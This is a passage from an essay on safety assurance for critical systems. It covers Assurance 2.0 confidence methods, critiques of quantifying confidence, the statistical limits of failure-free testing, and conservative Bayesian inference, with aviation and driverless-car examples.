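Haugen has a similar worry about AI. People often accept compliance with an international standard without asking for further justification. That makes sense if the standard reflects good industry practice, but for AI there may be no such practice yet, or it may be inadequate. An assessor then has to keep asking why the standard's requirements would make the system safe. McGeorge and Glomsrud add that old standards can also fail by preserving habits that no longer suit the technology.

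The same objection applies to DNV's own guidance. McGeorge and Glomsrud found little in standards about objectivity or the strength of knowledge, except in DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), which sets explicit requirements for both. Two years later, a DNV presentation on this guidance, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), still listed limited experience and knowledge among the challenges of assuring AI. DNV (2026) argues that methods proven in other safety-critical industries provide a robust starting point. This is plausible for organising an argument, but experience with ships gives engineers little idea how much testing a neural network needs.

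### Who sets the threshold

Defence Standard 00-55 required objective evidence, as though an assessor could answer yes or no to whether evidence is objective. If objectivity comes in degrees, somebody has to set the minimum degree that meets the requirement. Without a minimum, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since even the chief engineer's signed note that the press is safe is objective to some small degree.

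Standards set limits on failure rates, which have a unit. Objectivity has none, so a standard could not sensibly require an objectivity of at least 0.8. But it could set a minimum for one aspect of objectivity at a time, as IEC 61508 already does for the assessor's independence. It might also require two independent methods for every hazard that could kill, or a review panel with particular specialisms. Haugen's objection to scores doesn't rule this out, because experts would still judge the evidence as a whole once it had met the minimums.

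Somebody still has to choose the minimums, and Haugen holds that there is no universal threshold at which people should accept a claim. Brown, in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?*, describes the same problem in chemical regulation. Scientists deciding how much evidence they need about a chemical have to balance the danger of certifying a toxic one as safe against the harm of restricting a harmless one. They could not learn how to weigh one mistake against the other by collecting more data.

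The factory's owner loses money if an assessor wrongly rejects the press, while the operators risk injuring their hands if the assessor wrongly accepts it. The owner and the operators would probably choose different thresholds for accepting it. Douglas suggests that when people have legitimate but conflicting values, a judge can consider the whole range of values and take a balanced position, though she accepts that neutrality is sometimes wrong. A threshold halfway between the owner's and the operators' is not obviously fair when the owner risks money and the operators risk injury.

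Haugen wants the people affected by a system to have a say, and expects governments to use legislation and standards to represent those who can't be consulted directly, such as children and future generations. This works best where the standards are mature. For a new technology, an individual assessor may have to choose the threshold, and could be tempted to set it at whatever level the developer's evidence reaches. Publishing the threshold and the reasons for it before testing begins would make that harder.

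## The view that confidence is disciplined judgement

Setting the threshold for accepting a safety case takes judgement, and so does deciding that a case has reached it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the firm Adelard, and John Rushby accept this and try to discipline the judgement with rules, in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. Their paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) describes confidence in a case as a subjective judgement, which assessors should reach by rational methods and preferably by consensus.

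Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, examine a case from four perspectives:

- Logical soundness: does the top claim follow from the evidence and assumptions, and are these believable enough to count as true?
- Probabilistic assessment: how strongly should an assessor believe each claim, expressed as a number?
- Dialectical examination: which defeaters (specific doubts) could undermine the case, and has the developer answered them?
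- Residual risk: how much harm could come from the doubts that remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence. They treat soundness as most important and a numerical estimate of confidence as optional.

### Soundness and defeaters

A computer program can check that an argument has one top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption, but people have to judge whether each step is right. To make the steps deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby use "side-claims", which state the conditions under which the lower claims guarantee the one above. If an argument about the factory press takes the hazards one by one, a side-claim must state that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument also covers hazards in combination.

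Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer could support this side-claim with evidence that people diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That is only process evidence, so the side-claim remains uncertain, and the step is logically valid only because the uncertainty has moved there. They consider this an advantage because an assessor can see which claim to doubt.

An assessor who doubts any part of the case attaches a defeater to it, such as "The sensors would have missed a brief movement of the press." Until somebody resolves the defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, though not as false, because a badly tested press may still be safe. The developer might refute the defeater with a record of trials in which engineers closed the press briefly and the sensors detected every movement. If the defeater turns out to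 be true, the developer has to change the argument or the press, or show that the problem is too small to matter.

Developers should also look for defeaters themselves, to guard against confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge this search by its method and diligence, because a developer could inflate the number of defeaters with trivial variations.

Their software treats every step as sound unless somebody objects. An assessor who skimmed the case and one who studied it for a month could therefore leave identical diagrams. Their recommended "sentencing statement", in which assessors write down how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided, would help to tell the two apart.

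### What "indefeasible" demands

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification for a safety decision to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. They allow developers and assessors to stop work once the justification meets this standard.

An indefeasible case can still contain doubts. For example, a system may tolerate the failure of one sensor, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail on the same day. The developer may accept this as a residual doubt after showing that the risk, given its likelihood and worst consequences, is below an agreed threshold. Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a code analysis tool that raises warnings only a human can settle, and suggest that ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

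Real cases contain many such doubts. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists the sizes of six published cases, five of which reported residual defeaters. The counts ranged from 7 to 37, with the highest in a case for a medical ventilator. The ventilator case could still be indefeasible, but somebody would have to judge that none of the 37 doubts, alone or together, should change the decision.

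Whether any real case could meet the requirement depends on how strictly it is read. In the strict sense, it requires that no new information will overturn the decision. Nobody can confirm that a case meets it, because an accident like the one at Warsaw could always expose a false assumption. In the weaker sense, it requires only that assessors are confident, after a thorough search, that no such information exists. Real cases can meet that requirement, but so can a case that is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly use the weaker sense, and they concede that fallible humans cannot know that their premises are true.

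Engineering models also pose a problem because they often contain assumptions that everyone knows are false. An engineer might treat a steel frame as perfectly rigid because the error is too small to matter. *Understanding* (2026) relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". A developer can defend them in side-claims, though the paper suggests that the framework should represent them more explicitly. Otherwise, an assessor who takes soundness literally would have to reject almost any case that relies on a model.

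### Evidence has to discriminate

Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". For the press, the measured claim is that in 500 tests it never closed when it should not have, and the useful claim is that its logic cannot make it close unintentionally.

They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The counts were correct and seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour, but the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they came only from aircraft that had survived. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

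To judge how well evidence supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which philosophers and statisticians developed to express the weight of evidence. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(C | E) for the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. A high P(C | E) does not show that the evidence is strong, because the assessor may have been almost certain of the claim already. A measure due to John Maynard Keynes therefore compares belief before and after:

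Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Another measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime code-breaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Both are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

Suppose that an assessor thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 500 would be safe, and about 495 of those would pass. If unsafe systems pass half the time, 250 of them also pass, so 495 of the 745 systems that pass are safe, or about 66%. If unsafe systems pass only 5% of the time, 25 of them pass, so 495 of 520 are safe, or about 95%. The test result and the 99% figure that a developer might advertise are the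 same in both cases.

The table gives both measures, using logarithms to base 10, and adds an assessor who was already 95% confident.

| Belief before the test | Unsafe systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 50% | 97% | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The confident assessor's final belief is 97% after a poor test, which is higher than the neutral assessor's after a good one. Anyone who looked only at the final beliefs would wrongly conclude that the poor test was the stronger evidence.

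Keynes's measure needs care because the expert's starting confidence limits the possible score. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an expert who moves from neutral (50%) to confident (90%) scores 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But an expert who moves from 50% to complete certainty scores only 0.30. Good's measure has no such ceiling, and using it requires the expert to consider how often an unsafe system would pass.

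The measures also show why a second test may add little. Suppose unsafe systems pass the first test half the time. If a second test is just as good and has independent weaknesses, passing both raises belief from 66% to about 80%, but if every system that passes the first test also passes the second, belief stays at 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who had seen the earlier results. After many successful tests, such evidence might come from static analysis of the code.

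### Who chooses the pass rates

The figures of 99%, 50% and 5% are invented. Engineers might estimate the first figure for a real test by running it on systems they have good reason to think safe. The pass rate for unsafe systems is harder to estimate, because "unsafe" covers many faults. A press that closes by itself on every tenth cycle would fail almost any test, while one that does so only after a rare sequence of button signals would pass nearly every time. Engineers could plant faults in copies of the controller and count how many the test misses. But they would have to choose which faults to plant, and the real press may have a kind of fault that nobody thought of.

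Otherwise the figures come from experts. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a verbal scale on which "very confident" stands for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. They suggest asking for the same judgement in more than one form so that the expert can reconsider if the answers are inconsistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The belief before the test is also a judgement, whether it concerns the safety of a press or the chance that a program has no faults.

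Bloomfield and Rushby work through a larger example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. The network includes the chance that the test's method for telling a pass from a failure is wrong. With their numbers, a correct system passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07%. Passing raises the probability that a system is correct only from about 98.5% to 99.49%. A system that fails is still 59% likely to be correct.

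They then add a requirement that the specification be easy to test, which cuts the pass rate for incorrect systems to 13.33%. They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise for what it reveals about the relationships. In this example, an engineer could learn from the network that an unreliable method of judging the tests is a serious weakness, without believing any of the percentages.

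### A number for the whole argument

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the whole argument only after assessors have judged it sound. The number can help a developer compare two arguments or decide how much evidence to omit for a less dangerous system.

Their earlier methods multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, or added up the doubts. Both had the odd property that deleting a branch of the argument increased confidence in the top claim. They no longer recommend these methods for general use, and their 2025 report picks a calculation according to how the supporting claims relate to one another. It applies the options to three claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

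| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and any dependence is possible | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidences, each given the earlier claims | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part | Take the average | 85% |
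| They address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The 76% also depends on two extra estimates: 89% for the second claim given the first, and 95% for the third given the first two. Even careful refinement of the three starting figures could change the answer less than choosing a different row.

Oddly, the method can also lower confidence when favourable evidence is added. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor is 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from static analysis, that a program has no unreachable code. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the assessor's 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone,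 although the static analysis found nothing wrong. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for overlapping claims would give 95%.

None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that the developer chose the wrong top claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes this possibility among the uncertainties in applying Assurance 2.0 to AI.

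### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The main objection to such calculations comes from a NASA study, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the inventors' example and then change it until the result became implausible.

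They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. The other three did not really pass, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had an example that did not suit the exercise.

Some techniques let favourable evidence mask unfavourable evidence. In a counterexample for one technique, a system had 21 hazards and reasonably strong evidence that its designers had dealt with each. The technique scored the support for overall safety at 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard so that it pointed strongly towards danger, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the score dropped to 0.08.

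In another example, they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Anyone who distrusted the list that much would have little reason to believe the system was safe.

They also looked for evidence that the techniques worked. One set of papers reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another reported a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Most of the rest relied on a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors had to supply, and few papers explained how to turn the final figure into a decision. They concluded that there was "no plausible justification" for relying on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not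 claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong.

### Replies to the objection

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the techniques failed because they combined the assessment of soundness and strength. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor who saw strong evidence of danger from one hazard would declare the argument unsound and would not go on to calculate confidence. Their formula also multiplies confidence in the claims about individual hazards by confidence that the list of hazards is complete. If confidence in the list is close to zero, so is confidence in safety.

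Their reply about relabelling hazards is weaker. They call a similar example contrived and expect assessors to adjust their estimates sensibly. Suppose there are 20 equally worrying hazards, and an assessor is 95% confident about 19 of them but only 5% confident about the last. Her average confidence is 90.5%. If she merges the 19 into one hazard and gives the two remaining hazards equal weight, the average falls to 50%. Giving the merged hazard 95% of the weight restores 90.5%, so the formula works if somebody sets the weights correctly. But 90.5% is alarmingly high for a system with a hazard that is almost certainly uncontrolled, so the earlier check for soundness has to catch the problem.

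This reply deals with most of the arithmetic but does not meet Graydon and Holloway's request for evidence that different assessors would produce similar numbers, or that low numbers go with more accidents. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes another calculation, with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and again illustrates it with a simple example.

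Refusing to use numbers has drawbacks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials' different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. As an example of the drawbacks of using numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold.

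Another reply is to use the numbers only to find weak points. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025, *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*) treat confidence figures as starting points and examine how much the result changes when one figure changes. Their example is a train control system whose safety case has 42 items of evidence. They recorded who had produced and approved each item, and wrote a program to look for suspicious patterns. The program flagged that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

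This discovery is useful because the usual tree diagram doesn't show that distant branches depend on the same person. The two decimal places add nothing, and Hobbs and his co-authors would presumably agree, since they complain about spurious precision themselves. Counting Green's approvals would have revealed much of the problem. The calculation helps more when a project has several such weaknesses and time to investigate only one.

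Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, warn against even this use of probabilities, because a number does not show how much knowledge supports it. A figure of 0.9 may come from years of data or from a guess. They prefer to mark each claim true, false or uncertain, and to use "true" or "false" only when the knowledge is strong or when someone can reliably control the matter. In their example, software detects cracks in photographs about as well as experts using the same photographs. The top claim remains uncertain because of one open doubt, that experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. This method avoids false precision, but it gives a case with one small doubt the same verdict as a case with many serious ones. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases.

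Quantifying confidence also takes time. Diemert and Weber estimate 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, for a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence. They assume that putting a value on each item of evidence takes five minutes on average. That may be enough time to write down a number, but an assessor who first had to study a long test report would need far longer.

### How a formal model can hide a guess

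Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, had already described how formal structure can hide weak judgement. He observed that developers tend to set out raw evidence, such as test results, most rigorously, and then use expert judgement for hard questions like how much a good development process should add to confidence in the product. Nobody can examine the expert's reasoning, and the expert may not be able to explain it.

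Strigini and his colleagues had studied Bayesian networks for this purpose, and he found that small ones helped him clarify and correct his arguments. But the diagrams look easier to understand than they are, and people tend to build models too complex for them to check. He also thought that a model's results affect people's decisions even when they know the results are untrustworthy. In the earlier example, an engineer might guess that unsafe systems pass the test 5% of the time and calculate a 95% chance that the system is safe. A manager who hears only the 95% may be more confident than the engineer. People can also anchor on the figure and revise it too little when new evidence arrives.

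Assurance 2.0 addresses part of this problem by making experts state their judgements and inviting others to challenge them. Strigini would also require an argument for trusting the expert, based on relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He doubted that many experts in important applications could meet this requirement. For example, an engineer's estimate that a system will fail less than once in a million hours might not be confirmed or refuted during her career.

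## How much testing can show about rare failures

If an engineer's estimate of one failure in a million hours is only a judgement, testers can instead run the system and count the failures. Anyone can check the count, and honest observers should agree on it. But regulators often ask for rates much lower than one in a million hours. Catastrophic failures of an airliner's equipment must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type, which American and European regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours.

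That figure is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They concluded that no available method could show, before a complex program entered service, that it met such a requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached much the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

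### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

exp(−λt)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with t clean hours, set this chance to 5%:

exp(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

If a system runs for t hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/t per hour. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, the system has to run for about 3 billion hours without failing, which would take one copy about 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies running continuously about 340 years.

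The formula also works for equipment that acts only on demand, with the number of demands in place of hours, and the results can be much more encouraging for such equipment. The emergency shut-off for the chemical reactor, described earlier, is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 2,000. Testers could support that with 6,000 demands without a failure, which would take about four days at one a minute. Even if the 500 failure-free tests of the factory press were a random sample of real use, they would show only that the press closes unintentionally on fewer than about 0.6% of cycles, which could still mean up to about 30 times a day at 5,000 cycles a day.

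Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one fail.

Littlewood and Strigini instead asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore expect a 50% chance that the program will run for another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the expected chance of getting through the next billion hours without one is about one in a million.

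### What the count takes for granted

The bound holds only if the test reproduces real use, including rare input patterns. In October 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief spikes of false data to the flight control computers, which then pitched the aircraft's nose down. The computers' algorithm for rejecting false data could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, according to Flight Safety Australia's *beast in the machine* (2025). *In-flight upset*, by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, reports that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Even without that failure, those hours would have supported a bound of only about one failure in 9 million hours.

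The system must also stay the same. Once a fault found in testing is fixed, the earlier hours without failure were recorded on a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can rule this out only if the new version runs for a long time.

Someone also has to notice every failure, which can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that makes a driverless car brake when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, so the failure count depends partly on a model. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which doesn't distinguish missed dangers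 from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

Finally, the formula assumes that each hour or demand is an independent trial. If the tests resemble one another, a long run of successes may only show that one success tends to follow another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor who allows for this can eventually become less confident as more tests pass without failure.

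### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers have tried to avoid the long test by extrapolating from the faults they find. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures, each followed by a repair, to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

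Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example, a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

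Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult input. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

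Testers also cannot establish that a particular set of versions fails independently. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no shared failure, and engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability several hundred times. To rule out such rare shared failures, they would need a test far too long to run.

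In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made it practical to simulate very long periods of operation, but they add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment can detect a wrong answer. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment cannot detect the dangerous failure, a faulty system has at least a 1% chance of passing the test, however long the simulation runs.

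### Starting from the belief that there may be no faults

Assessors usually start with some opinion of a system. They may have seen a proof of the code, a careful hazard analysis or the team's earlier products. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the results of failure-free testing while assuming as little else as possible. Researchers at City, University of London developed much of it.

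In the simplest form, the assessor gives a probability p that the system is free of faults that could cause the dangerous failure. If p is to mean anything for safety, "faults" has to include mistakes in the specification, like the one at Warsaw, as well as coding errors. A fault-free system never fails in this way. A faulty one fails at some unknown rate q per hour. After n clean hours, the probability that the system is faulty is

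(1 − p)e^(−qn) / [p + (1 − p)e^(−qn)]

The chance of failure in the next hour is this probability multiplied by q. The assessor does not know q, so the method uses the value that makes the chance of failure highest. The table shows the effect for p = 0.95 and 10,000 clean hours.

| Failure rate if the system is faulty | Chance that a faulty system passes | Chance that the system is faulty, given that it passed | Chance of failure in the next hour |
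|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.0002% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 37% | 1.9% | 1,900 in a billion |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 90% | 4.5% | 450 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 5.0% | 50 in a billion |

The test would almost certainly have revealed a fault that caused frequent failures, and a fault that causes very rare failures adds little risk in the hour after the test. The greatest risk comes from a fault that causes a failure about once in the length of the test.

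The exact maximum takes a little calculus. Write x for qn and r for p/(1 − p). The chance of failure in the next hour becomes

(1/n) × x / (1 + re^x)

The chance of failure in the next hour is largest when 1 + re^x = xre^x, which rearranges to (x − 1)e^x = (1 − p)/p. The maximum is then (x − 1)/n. For p = 0.95, x ≈ 1.019, so the chance is at most about 0.019/n. For p = 0.5, x ≈ 1.278, so it is at most about 0.278/n.

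These results agree with the published theorems. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that concentrating all the faulty cases at a single failure rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. For one future demand, 1 minus their formula for the chance of survival is the expression maximised here, except that they use (1 − q)^n where this derivation uses e^(−qn). Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a more general solution. For one future demand, with a probability p that the failure rate is exactly zero, it reduces to the same (x − 1)/n, apart from a negligible term.

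| Prior belief p that the system is fault free | Highest chance of failure in the next hour | Clean hours needed for one in a billion | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.278/n | 278 million | 32 years |
| 0.9 | 0.039/n | 39 million | 4.5 years |
| 0.95 | 0.019/n | 19 million | 2.2 years |
| 0.99 | 0.0037/n | 3.7 million | 5 months |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of failure in the next hour at about 1/n, and would need a billion clean hours. (The 3 billion hours calculated earlier answer a stricter question, about an upper bound on the failure rate.)

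Prior belief also helps with longer predictions. The observer with no opinion gives a 50% chance that the system will run without failure for as long again, but p = 0.5 raises the chance to at least 83%, and p = 0.9 to at least 97%. Over any future period, the chance of no failure is at least p. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a 90% belief in the absence of catastrophic faults might therefore satisfy the aviation rule by itself. They still want a test, because the public would not accept a 10% chance that the aircraft has a fault which might cause a crash on one flight in a hundred.

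### Two assessors with the same log

Suppose two assessors examine the same log of 10,000 failure-free hours, one starting with p = 0.95 and the other with p = 0.5. The second assessor's figure for the chance of failure in the next hour will be almost 15 times the first's. Running the test for another 100,000 hours would reduce both figures but leave their ratio unchanged, because each is a constant divided by n. Although the log is objective evidence, it cannot show which assessor is right about p unless the system fails.

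A single failure would show that the system is not fault free, so both assessors would have to abandon p and start again. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage of the method, since engineers react in much the same way when a supposedly faultless product fails. A strong prior can also make the test longer once failures are expected. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar methods to driverless cars and finds that, after 43 deaths, the conservative calculation requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others.

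The result also depends on what assessors assume about the failure rate of a faulty system, and an assumption that seems cautious can make the result too optimistic. For example, an assessor might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any chance of failure per demand between 0 and 1, which means it fails half the time on average. Nearly all systems that bad would fail the test, so a clean result almost rules out a fault. If a system has a 50% chance of being faulty before testing and then handles 10,000 demands without failure, this assumption puts the chance of failure on the next demand at about one in 100 million. The worst-case assumption about the failure rate makes that chance some 2,800 times higher.

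The value of p has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's earlier products. If somebody with no prior opinion sees a method succeed n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. Ten faultless products would justify a probability of about 92%, and eighteen would justify 95%. Few developers have made eighteen similar critical systems, and products that have not yet failed may still contain faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest allowing for this by assuming that the earlier products' failure rate is close to zero instead of exactly zero.

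Another source is experience of how many faults a checking method misses. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such data, p is largely the assessor's judgement. But conservative Bayesian inference shows how much depends on that judgement, and the assessor doesn't have to guess the whole range of possible failure rates.

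### The reply from aviation's safety record

Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of requiring a statistical demonstration that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". But airliners are extremely safe, so the method seems sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby think this record justifies certification, and attribute it to strong prior confidence that the software has few or no critical faults.

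In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby tries to explain the record with conservative Bayesian inference. All the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. But at first a regulator needs confidence only in the first few months of service with a small fleet, not in the whole life of the type. If no failures occur in those months, they support confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet. Rushby takes p to be at least 0.9 and uses Strigini and Povyakalo's result to argue that each stage can be about ten times as long as all the experience before it.

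A value of p = 0.9 is too low to support this explanation. In the worst case, 1,000 clean test flights would leave about a 7% chance of a catastrophic failure in the next 9,000 flights, which no regulator would knowingly accept. Raising p to 0.99 cuts this to about 0.7%. If Rushby's account is right, either certification justifies much more than 90% confidence, or the faults that remain are usually much less dangerous than the worst case. The safety record fits both possibilities. The record also reflects what happens after a fault appears, since airlines report incidents, investigators examine them, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet.

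Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply the same approach to driverless cars. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the risk stays below an agreed limit. Accident-free driving extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If past driving supports another million miles, a fleet that covers 10,000 miles a day will use them up in 100 days, and a fleet ten times larger will do so in ten. A company that expands quickly could therefore drive past its horizon even if it never has an accident. Bishop and colleagues also show how much prior belief can matter. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. That falls to 69 million for an assessor who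 is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

Unlike testing, service history comes from real use, and it provides far more hours than any laboratory could. But even a very large fleet may not provide enough. By Rushby's count, the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2017, or 93 million hours at about 90 minutes each. Even if none of those flights had suffered a catastrophic equipment failure, the hours alone would support a failure rate of about one in 31 million hours, some 30 times higher than the requirement allows. Manufacturers also change equipment and software over the years, so not all of those hours concern the same system. After the Qantas accident, Airbus redesigned the algorithm that had failed, which made the aircraft safer, but the new algorithm had no service history.

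The evidence also comes after people have taken the risk. Passengers on the early flights of a new aircraft type are, in effect, taking part in the test. Even a good record can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Extending a good record to a new product takes a further judgement. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and know of no convincing way to measure the similarity. An assessor can count the accident-free flights of earlier designs, but has to judge how many of them should count in favour of the new one.

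## How assessors decide when the evidence falls short

In Britain, independent safety assessors (ISAs), who judge safety cases, have guidance from their own profession. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), supported by four engineering and computing institutions, defines the job as "the formation of a judgement". The assessor must judge whether a system's safety requirements suit its planned use and whether the system meets them. The work has five tasks: understanding the scope and context, choosing a cost-effective strategy, gathering evidence, forming the judgement and dealing with the consequences.

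### From the plan to the opinion

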